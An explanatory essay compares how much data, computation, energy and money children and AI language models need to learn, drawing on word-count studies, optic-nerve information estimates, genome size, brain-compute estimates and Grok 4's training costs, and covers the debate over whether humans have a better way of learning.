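# Sample efficiency in people and machines, and the copying of trained models

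## What sample efficiency is, and what it means to copy a trained model

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The term comes from machine learning, where a sample is one training example, and "data efficiency" means the same thing. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than AI systems. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. A child speaks fluently after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words used to train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Machines have the advantage that a company can copy a trained model exactly, as often as it likes, while every person has to learn to read, drive or keep accounts from the beginning.

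Researchers disagree about how much each of these facts matters. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from using "efficient" and "copy" loosely.

### Skill plotted against data

The usual way to show sample efficiency is a learning curve, a plot of performance against the amount of training data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as a learning method's average error on new examples as the number of training examples grows. For each number, the error is averaged over many randomly drawn training sets of that size. Testing on new examples is essential because a learner can do well on the examples it trained on just by memorising them. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who drew what are generally considered the first learning curves in 1885, counted the repetitions a person needed to memorise a string of nonsense syllables, so he was testing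 recall of practised material.

The formula error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c* often fits measured curves. *a* sets the starting point, *b* sets how fast the error falls, and *c* is the error that remains however much data is added. Suppose two learners have no such floor. Learner A has a 40% error rate after one example, and each tenfold increase in data cuts its error by about a fifth. Learner B starts at 100%, but each tenfold increase cuts its error in half.

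| Target error | Examples A needs | Examples B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 55 |
| 20% | 1,024 | 214 |
| 10% | about 1,050,000 | about 2,150 |

At 30% error, learner A is three times as sample-efficient as learner B. At 20%, B is nearly five times as efficient as A, and at 10%, almost five hundred times. So a claim that people are a thousand times more efficient than models means little without a stated level of skill. If one learner's error never gets as low as the target, however much data it has, the ratio is undefined.

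Real curves cross too. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression, which is simple and rigid, with decision trees, which are more flexible. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression doing better on little data and decision trees on a lot. In another comparison, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Some curves may also cross beyond the largest dataset tested. It is also unsafe to assume that a curve is smooth between two measured points. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected curves for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected steady improvement with diminishing returns. In some cases, more data increased the error. The learning methods were mostly classical ones applied to tables of data, so we can infer little about language models from this result.

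Prior knowledge further complicates the comparison, because a learner that has it starts partway along its learning curve. Suppose learner A has already practised on 1,000 examples of a task so similar that all the practice carries over. A now needs only 24 new examples to reach 20% error, while B needs 214. If we count only new examples, A ranks first at that error level, where B was well ahead before, although neither learner's way of learning has changed. Machine-learning researchers call whatever a learner brings to a task its prior, whether the learner inherited it, had it built in or learned it earlier.

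François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skills. Chollet argues that high skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough of either priors or experience. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge its engineers had programmed into it. As an example of skill that comes from experience, Chollet imagines little more than a lookup table, which matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored and returns the action recorded there. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game but would still be useless at a new one. A fair test therefore has to control for priors, experience, and how much the test differs from anything the learner has encountered. Few popular comparisons between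 people and machines control for all three.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly the units affect one another. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of AI journalism from Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training consists of adjusting them.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts all the network's weights slightly so that it would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November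 2025), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a great convenience of this stage is that developers don't need to think hard about which data to include, because they include everything.

After pretraining, a network can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant. Developers then train it on worked examples written by experts in each field, and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make well-graded behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, as Sutskever described it, the model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and the single grade at the end is the training signal for every step.

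Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) explains why the two methods go together. Reward can only strengthen a correct solution that the model already has some chance of producing, and the worked examples give it that chance. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, down to specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. Patel also points out that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reward training may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. The gap is therefore much smaller when measured in problems than in attempts.

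Then the developer stops training, saves the weights as a file and releases the model. The weights stay fixed from then on. As Transformer points out, a user who praises an answer does not change them. Models can still learn from material in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, rates them highly at this. They often need only a few examples of an unfamiliar notation or writing style, about as few as a person would. But they lose what they learned this way when the conversation ends. The "memory" features in commercial chatbots keep notes outside the model and insert them into later prompts.

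The same essay reports that no frontier model of the time updated its weights while in use. There may be minor exceptions. The start-up Engram advertises models that are "always training", though a slogan discussed on an investor's podcast is weak evidence. Engram's staff appear in that podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Developers can also attach a small set of extra trainable weights to a frozen model, which works for modest adjustments but not for large new skills.

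### Copying the file and running the copy

A trained model's weights are numbers in a file, so a computer can copy them without loss. A copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware, when it becomes an instance. Two instances of the same file have the same skills, but they may answer the same question differently because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

Nobody can copy a person's knowledge the way a trained model can be copied. What an accountant knows about tax lies in the connections between nerve cells in one brain, built up over years, and no instrument can copy that pattern into another brain. The accountant has to explain and demonstrate, and the trainee has to rebuild the knowledge through practice. Printing made textbooks cheap to copy, but each reader still has to study them.

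Copies are convenient partly because their weights are fixed, which lets a provider process many users' requests in a single batch with one shared set of weights. If each user's copy kept learning, the copies would diverge and batching would become less efficient. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that any method of learning during use will face this obstacle. Continued learning could also let copies combine their knowledge. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel imagines a possible future system whose instances learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they have learned, which people cannot do because they cannot merge their minds.

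People often say that AI labour has almost no marginal cost, meaning that one more unit of it is nearly free. Whether that is true depends on the unit. Three different costs are involved:

- Training the model costs a great deal, and the developer pays it once per model, however many people go on to use it.
- Copying the file takes some storage and a data transfer. This is the cost that really is close to zero.
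- Running an instance takes specialised chips and electricity for as long as the instance works, and a second instance working at the same time needs its own share of both.

According to *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. One running instance needs far fewer, but still a few dozen.

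Suppose training a model costs *F*, running one instance for an hour costs *r*, and all the instances together work *N* hours over the model's life. Ignoring the trivial cost of making the copies, an average hour of work costs *F*/*N* + *r*. As *N* grows, *F*/*N* shrinks towards zero while *r* stays the same. The cost of a person's education is also spread over working hours, but only those of one career.

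### Three views of the gap

Sutskever and Patel both think that current AI lacks something basic. Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so quick human learning in those areas may owe a lot to inherited priors. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people still learn them well, which suggests to Sutskever that people have a better way of learning. Patel estimates that models train on close to a million times as much language data as a person receives, and he doubts that larger models can make up the difference. He also notes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, while a pretrained model still seems to need something like that. This seems to conflict with how readily models learn from a prompt, but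 the two observations may concern different things, since Patel means dependable skill stored in the weights and a prompt adjusts a model only temporarily.

Other writers on AI think the comparison is unfair. The teenager in the driving lesson has spent about sixteen years watching things move and learning what people do, while the network may have started from random numbers. A child hears the word "zebra" while looking at a zebra, but a model trained only on text has to infer the meaning from the words around it. Developers also had little reason to reduce the amount of data they used while text was plentiful and computation was scarcer. These writers argue that most of the gap disappears when both learners start with similar knowledge, and that known techniques can close much of the rest, often by using more computation. Sceptics have a good reply about driving. If a general learning method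 could absorb eighteen years' worth of video, games and books and then learn to drive in thirty hours, somebody would surely have used it by now, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do. The defenders answer that such a model might be too big for a computer that fits in a car, but they narrow the disagreement by conceding that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

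The remaining view is that the gap matters little, because the cost of training is spread over many copies. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that because a model can be trained once and run in any number of copies, developers can justify spending far more on training it than anyone could spend on teaching one person. They also argue that this gives AI increasing returns to scale. Patel accepts much of this but thinks that something basic is missing. Since what a model learns serves "billions of sessions", he writes, developers can be "ludicrously inefficient in training them and still be wildly in the green". His reservation is about work that nobody can prepare a model for in advance. He thinks this includes a good part of software engineering, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. When a task comes up only once, in one firm, the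 cost of training can be spread over only a few sessions, so the amount of data needed to learn the task matters again.

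## Estimates of the data a child receives: words, senses and evolution

Any comparison of how much data people and models need depends on what counts as a person's data. Most of the debate is about words, because language models train mainly on text. But a child also spends all day looking at things and handling them, and starts life with a brain that natural selection has been shaping for hundreds of millions of years. If only words count, a child learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of times less data than a current model. If the senses count too, the gap is far smaller and may even reverse, depending on where in the nervous system one measures.

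### Words heard and read

The most direct evidence comes from recorders small enough to fit in a child's pocket. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers in the Denver area collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings from 329 families with children between two months and four years old. Software counted the words that adults spoke near the child, including words meant for others, and left out television. The average was about 12,700 words a day, or 4.6 million a year. Adults talked somewhat more around babies under five months, but after that the daily count stayed flat. If that rate held for the rest of childhood, a child would hear about 56 million words by age 12.

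The number of adult words children hear varies widely between homes. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports a higher average of 17,267 a day for 84 two-year-olds, with individual children ranging from about 4,200 to 34,400. Some of that spread may come from unusual days, because in Denver a family's count on one day only moderately predicted its count a month later. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists averages from earlier home recordings of 972 to 2,729 words an hour. The Denver figure works out to about 1,060 an hour.

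In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Michael Frank (2023), a cognitive scientist at Stanford, takes a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, and 100,000 a month as a lower bound for children who grow up with little talk around them. By age 20, that comes to roughly 200 million words at the upper bound and 30 million at the lower. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a keen reader might have reached 400 million by that age. At the lower bound, a child has heard only 6 million words by the age of five, but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

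In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour and estimates a total of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, 15 waking hours a day for 18 years gives 197 million words. That is about 260 million tokens, but the difference is too small to affect his argument. His hourly rate is nearly double the Denver rate, but it includes reading and falls within the range of the other recordings.

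Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start producing recognisable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, and Wilkins (2026) repeats the estimate in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. An average Denver child would need a little over two years to hear 10 million words and more than six to hear 30 million, so the upper figure must describe very talkative homes. The usual figure for age 12 or 13 is 100 million words, which is also the larger of two word limits in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes the competition's datasets as closer in size to what a child hears up to age 13. The Denver rate gives 60 million words by age 13 and Frank's upper bound gives 156 million, so 100 million is a fair middle value.

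All these counts may overstate how many words children learn from, because they include overheard speech, which may teach them little. In a study that recorded 29 Spanish-learning toddlers, the children whom adults spoke to more had larger vocabularies, but the amount of speech they overheard made no measurable difference.

### How large the gap in words is

Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, and the best figures for models come from developers who release their weights. An essay on the forum LessWrong, written partly in reply to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The table below compares each person with models trained on 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

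| Person | Words received | 15 trillion tokens is | 40 trillion tokens is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler at first sentences | 10–30 million | 375,000 to 1.1 million times more | 1 to 3 million times more |
| Child of 12 or 13 | 100 million | 110,000 times more | 300,000 times more |
| 20-year-old, Frank's lower bound | 30 million | 375,000 times more | 1 million times more |
| Young adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 56,000 times more | 150,000 times more |
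| 20-year-old keen reader, Frank's upper bound | 400 million | 28,000 times more | 75,000 times more |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which is rounded up. Dividing 10 trillion tokens by his 200 million gives 50,000, and dividing 100 trillion gives 500,000. A millionfold gap would require 200 trillion training tokens, five times the largest corpus listed above, though Patel does allow for hundreds of trillions at the frontier.

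Older ratios are lower because the models were smaller. In 2023 Frank estimated a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, using models trained on half a trillion to one trillion tokens. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, in *Brains over Bots* (2025), says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the Denver rate, a person would receive about 430 billion words in that time, close to the corpus of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. A 40-trillion-token corpus would take about six and a half million years.

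These ratios are harder to interpret. A ratio of data means little unless both learners have reached the same level of skill, and the toddler, who produces the most extreme ratio, is nowhere near the model's level. A model's corpus also covers law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, more than any one person learns. Sutskever acknowledged this in his interview with Patel, saying that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply somehow". Some of the model's trillions of tokens therefore contribute to breadth, but the totals don't show how many.

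Differences in testing also complicate the comparison. Frank notes that researchers usually give models complicated reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap when the tests are comparable, because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered only a tiny fraction as much language. The poor performance of models trained on little text also suggests a gap. In 2023 Frank wrote that a model trained on a human-sized amount could at best manage incoherent autocompletion. In 2026 he said of training GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 30 million words that "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Breadth can't explain that difference, since neither the child nor the small model has much of it.

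Frank suggests that the kind of language may matter as well as the amount. Adults simplify what they say to small children, talk about whatever is in front of them, and respond to what the child says. A model in pretraining gets text written by strangers and cannot ask questions. One commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that people can seek out the information they lack and have their own mistakes corrected. The essay is sceptical of one version of this idea, that children learn quickly because they get lessons in a sensible order. Children pick up most of what they know without a curriculum, and adults become fluent faster by living among speakers of a language than by taking classes.

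### Adding the senses

People who think the comparison is unfair usually point to the data children receive through their eyes. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a blog post about Llama 65B, gives an early version of this argument but overestimates how much visual data reaches the brain. The model's training text was 1.4 trillion tokens, or 22.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per token. A three-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has lived through about 47 million waking seconds, so the child would match the model by receiving an average of 474,000 bits per second. The post estimates that a single glance contains 26 billion bits, which would put the child far ahead, by treating the eyes as two cameras of 576 megapixels each. However, the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, discards most of this data before it reaches the brain.

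Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, moved the count to the optic nerve. According to the LessWrong essay, the slides for a talk he gave at Harvard in 2024 contained this estimate for a four-year-old:

- Two million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, deliver about 1.15 million billion bytes, or 1,150 terabytes.
- A corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each takes up 20 terabytes.

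By this estimate, the child has received about 57 times as much data, and would have received about 170 times as much by age 12 at the same rate. The estimate's weakest assumption is that each fibre carries 10 bytes (80 bits) a second.

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information a guinea pig's retina sends to the brain each second. They showed isolated retinas films of natural scenes, repeating each film 60 to 100 times, and recorded the electrical spikes of the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A cell's spikes vary because the picture changes and because the cell is noisy. Variation between showings of the same film has to be noise, so subtracting it from the total variation leaves the information about the picture. The cells averaged 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. Together, the guinea pig's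 roughly 100,000 fibres carried about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, which puts it near 10 million bits a second.

The LessWrong essay redoes LeCun's sum with 10 bits a second per fibre. It also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth, since both eyes see much the same scene, and allows for larger text corpora:

- Vision to age 12: 1 million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 300 terabytes.
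- Text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

Vision is now ahead by a factor of 15. The 4 bits per token reflect how predictable English is. Each character carries only about one bit of new information, and a token is about four characters long. Counting the full 16 bits each token takes up on disk lowers the factor to about 4.

Later measurements of individual cells, including in other animals, broadly support the rate of 10 bits a second. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports about 7.5 in awake mice. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites values as high as 21 in guinea pigs and as low as 1.8 in rabbits, although the rabbits' cells were responding to flashing spots, which are much simpler than natural scenes. Replacing 10 with these two extremes would change the factor of 15 to about 30 or about 3.

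Adding up the cells is more doubtful, because neighbouring cells often carry the same information. Koch and colleagues knew this and treated the cells as independent to get a first estimate. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* reconstructed the path of a moving bar from the activity of salamander retinal cells. The reconstruction improved quickly over the first few cells and then hardly at all, because each extra cell mostly repeated what the others had already supplied. The signal also repeats over time. A child who spends a morning in one kitchen receives a steady 10 million bits a second, but very little of that is new by lunchtime. The estimate removes the repetition from the text but leaves most of it in the visual data, so 15 is probably too high.

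A bigger uncertainty is where along the visual pathway to count the data. *The restless brain* gives rates for three points, and its figure for the optic nerve is about a tenth of the one based on guinea pigs. Multiplying each rate by the same 200 million seconds gives very different totals.

| Where the count is taken | Bits per second | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the retina | 10 billion | 12,500 times more |
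| Optic nerve, scaled up from guinea pigs | 12 million | 15 times more |
| Optic nerve, *The restless brain* | 1 million | about the same |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 80 times less |

To compare learners, we should presumably count data at the point where learning begins. If the eye's compression is mostly inherited, that point lies somewhere behind the optic nerve, and the lower rows are the relevant ones. The rates keep falling further into the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human thought at about 10 bits a second. It illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player takes a few seconds to think of a thing and a good guesser identifies it from about a million possibilities with 20 yes-or-no answers.

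Patel also estimates sensory data, and his figure is far lower than the one based on the optic nerve. He puts everything a person sees, hears and feels by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still hundreds of times less than a frontier corpus. The two estimates differ because tokens and bits are different units. Ten to a hundred billion tokens over 18 years is about 30 to 300 per waking second. A model that accepts images typically cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into one token, so a few hundred tokens is about one still picture. The optic-nerve estimate is 12 million bits per second, as much information as 3 million tokens of text. Patel is in effect estimating how much sensory data a current model would take in if it lived a person's life, while LeCun was estimating how much the nerve can carry. The LessWrong essay says that a child's sensory stream plausibly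 matches a frontier corpus even when counted in tokens, but its calculation supports the claim only in bits.

In a comment on the essay, Byrnes objects that the comparison leaves out the images that frontier models train on along with text. If everything that comes through the child's optic nerve counts, he argues, those images should count too. He guesses that they would add a lot to the model's total.

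### People who grow up without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Patel both have a more basic objection to the sensory argument. They argue that people blind from birth, and even people both deaf and blind, become as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. If the large amount of visual data were what made people such quick learners, losing it should seriously impair their learning. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and still develop general intelligence.

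How much this proves depends on how much sensory data a blind child loses. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of what the senses deliver, and that vision and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. If so, a blind child keeps less than a hundredth of the data, which is much less information than a 40-trillion-token corpus contains, even on the optic-nerve count, and the sensory explanation fails for at least some people. The LessWrong essay gives a different guess, that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might double the visual total. A blind child would then keep half of the data, which is still more than the corpus contains. Neither estimate is based on measurements like those for the retina.

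Defenders of the sensory argument could also stop relying on the volume of sensory data and argue instead that the senses help by giving words something to refer to. Fairly little sensory data may be enough for that. Touch and movement teach many of the same things as sight, such as that objects are solid, persist and fall when dropped. This view is close to Frank's, in which a child's words are connected to things, while a text-only model has to work out the world from language alone. It fits the evidence from blind people well. But anyone who adopts it can no longer argue that children only seem efficient because they receive more data than models do.

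The point about deaf people is weaker, because Patel gives no count of how much signing they see, and a deaf child whose parents sign fluently may see a great deal.

### What the genome can hold

Some people argue that a child's data should include evolution, with billions of years of natural selection as the real pretraining and childhood as a small final stage. Patel replies that the genome is small compared with a model's weights. Human DNA is about 3 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to store, so the genome comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte per letter, but the smaller figure strengthens his case. He estimates that a frontier model has about 5 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, those weights would take up as much space as more than 6,000 genomes.

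The genome is also far too small to specify each of the brain's connections. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells influence each other, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. It also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system. Our ancestors therefore cannot have passed on their experience as a trained network. At 4 bits a token, the genome's 750 megabytes equal the information in about 1.5 billion tokens of text, which would be a trivial addition to a modern training run.

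The genome still matters, because a short set of instructions can determine a great deal. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours" takes up almost no space and determines billions of connections. Neuroscientists, following Anthony Zador, call this limit a "genomic bottleneck", because only what can be written as compact rules is inherited. The program that trains a language model is also tiny compared with the weights it produces, and a better program would make up for a lot of missing data. Patel accepts this. He thinks evolution found something like good settings and good loss functions (measures of the error that training tries to reduce), while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within one lifetime.

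One compact thing that evolution might have supplied is knowledge of the world, or at least a readiness to acquire it. Frank describes one theory that infants have inborn expectations about objects, people and events, and another that the brain's layout merely guides them towards such knowledge early on. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum favours early structure. "Humans are intelligent from the start," he says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He contrasts this with current AI, which can "start very dumb and become very smart".

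Another possibility is that the brain has a better learning rule. Nobody knows how the brain determines which synapses to change, but it is very unlikely to use backpropagation, the method developers use to work out how each weight contributed to an error. The LessWrong essay argues that this difference probably doesn't explain much, because the more brain-like methods researchers have tried perform worse than backpropagation on large networks. That is evidence only against the methods tried, and the brain's actual rule could still be better.

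On Patel's podcast, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone made the case for reward functions, the built-in signals that make some outcomes feel good and others bad. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval could steer a child towards useful experience and help it learn more from each hour. Game-playing agents with a built-in reward for novelty provide some support for this. They have succeeded at games where earlier agents made almost no progress, although this is better evidence that they can find a solution than that they need little data. Byrnes, who has written a lot about reward functions, doesn't think they account for most of the gap. He thinks the brain learns and plans with an internal model of the world in a way that AI researchers haven't yet discovered.

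Sutskever's favourite example of something small and inherited is emotion. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions work like what machine-learning researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. With such an estimate, a learner doesn't have to wait for a grade at the end of a long attempt. A chess player who loses a piece knows right away that something went wrong, and a teenager at the wheel can tell within minutes how badly the drive is going without an instructor's score. Sutskever thinks human emotions are fairly simple, perhaps simple enough to map out completely, so they would easily fit in 750 megabytes. He also thinks anything a value function makes possible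 can be done without one, only more slowly. If that is right, a value function could explain much of why people learn so quickly without being the basic thing he believes is missing.

The genome is therefore too small for evolution to have supplied the equivalent of trillions of tokens. Its size doesn't show how much data a few hundred megabytes of well-chosen rules might save a learner. The LessWrong essay points out that recreating those rules could also be expensive for AI developers, because evolution found them by trying out an enormous number of lifetimes.

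### Skills too new to have evolved

Sutskever bases his case that people have a better way of learning than machines on mathematics and programming, because he credits evolution with older skills such as sight. He is fairly sure that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time inside his parents' house. He had seen very little data, with very little variety, so he is willing to believe that much of this ability was inherited. He does not think evolution can explain the newer skills in the same way, and concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

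Patel noted in the interview that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but he and Sutskever agreed that people are still better at learning. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble an extreme version of the first.

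The obvious reply is that a new skill can use parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes. The best-studied case is reading, which natural selection has had no time to shape the brain for, since the earliest scripts are only about 5,000 years old. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) explains that learning to read takes over a patch of visual cortex that evolved for other purposes, and that this patch responds specially to letters only in people who have learned to read. Neuroscientists call this neuronal recycling. Mathematics might similarly use an inherited sense of space and quantity, and programming might use whatever lets people follow a sequence of instructions. If so, the recency of a skill is much weaker evidence about whether evolution helps people learn it than Sutskever's argument requires.

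Psychologists who follow David Geary distinguish abilities that children develop by playing and exploring from skills such as reading, arithmetic and scientific reasoning, which their distant ancestors never needed. Bjorklund (2026), in *Is Evolutionary Educational Psychology Relevant in the Age of AI?*, describes the second group as an evolutionary mismatch. Children pick up speech without lessons but have to be taught to read, which is roughly what one would expect if inherited priors helped a lot with the older abilities and less with the newer ones. Although people learn the newer skills more slowly than speech, they still learn them quickly compared with models. A student may need years of school to become good at algebra, but not trillions of tokens of text.

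Recycling also becomes a weaker objection as it is used to explain a wider range of skills. An inherited ability to recognise shapes is a specific prior, and it makes sense that it would help with letters. A prior that helped with algebra, Python and contract law would have to be so general that it would be hard to distinguish from a better way of learning, which Sutskever says people have. He takes human beings as proof that a machine could have it too. He says he has opinions about how it works but can't discuss them in public.

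## Estimates of the years, computation, energy and money in a childhood and a training run

Learning takes more than data. Raising someone to adulthood takes about twenty years, a great deal of brain activity, and a lot of food and money. Training a model also takes time, computation, energy and money.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has the best public estimates of any large model. Epoch AI lists its training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Newer models have probably used more, because frontier training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, but their developers publish too little for a comparable estimate. Even for Grok 4, Epoch AI had to rely on vague public statements by xAI. The estimate for the brain comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and the household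 costs come from the US Department of Agriculture.

| | One person to age 20 | Grok 4's final training run | The run compared with the person | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 years | 7 weeks or more | up to 140 times shorter | Epoch AI |
| Computation | 6 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 800 times more (8 to 80,000) | Carlsmith; Epoch AI |
| Energy | 17.5 MWh of food (3.5 for the brain alone; 1,600 for all the energy an average American uses) | 310,000 MWh of electricity | 18,000 times more (190 to 89,000) | Epoch AI |
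| Money | $540,000 ($460,000 to $730,000, depending on family income) | $490 million | 900 times more (670 to 1,070) | US Department of Agriculture; Epoch AI |

The final run is the one that produces the released model. It leaves out the experiments that came before.

### Calendar time

Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip. A single chip would have needed 28,000 years. xAI's cluster of about 200,000 chips could have done the work in 51 days if none ever stood idle, but the real schedule was certainly longer. Training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to their increasing length.

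A developer can shorten a training run by buying more chips, which can process different parts of the data at once and then combine their adjustments to the weights. A run's length therefore depends mostly on how many chips the developer could afford, and it is poor evidence of how efficiently the model learns. Adding teachers does not shorten a childhood in the same way.

### Computation in a brain

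Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do everything a brain can do. This differs slightly from asking how much the brain computes, because nerve cells don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, and there may be ways to do what they do with less computation.

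Carlsmith's preferred method starts from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Another method takes the computation a machine uses for a task that one part of the brain does, such as object recognition in the visual cortex, and scales it up to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does or how much of that an image classifier reproduces.

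Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do no more than that many FLOP a second. Carlsmith also sketches a method based on how much information moves around the brain, but he did not vet it.

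He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warns that the experts he talked to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low numbers. The estimate also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit computers more than arithmetic does.

Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a childhood comes to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much. To match it, a brain would have to do the equivalent of 8 × 10^17 FLOP every second for 20 years, eight times the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. The limit from physics is far higher, so a childhood could involve more computation than any training run so far, but his estimates make this unlikely.

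The gap in computation, a factor of 800, is much smaller than the gap in words. Patel estimates that a young adult has received roughly 260 million tokens of language, which works out to 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP of brain activity per token. A run of Grok 4's size on 40 trillion tokens would use about 190 times less computation per token. The comparison is very rough because most of what the brain does has nothing to do with language, but it gives some support to the view that people need fewer words partly because they do more computation on each one.

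The same numbers can also support the view that something basic is missing. One H100 can perform a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so if Carlsmith's central figure is right, a single chip matches the brain in raw arithmetic. Byrnes has guessed that, with the right algorithm, one consumer graphics card would be enough to run human-level AI and even to train it from scratch.

### From a lifetime to a forecast

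Carlsmith wrote his report partly to give his colleague Ajeya Cotra a number. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", she tried to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An anchor is a guess, based on biology, at how much computation the training would take.

The lowest guess, called the lifetime anchor, is that training a machine takes as much computation as one brain performs while growing up. Cotra counted growing up as a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which at 10^15 FLOP per second gives 10^24 FLOP.

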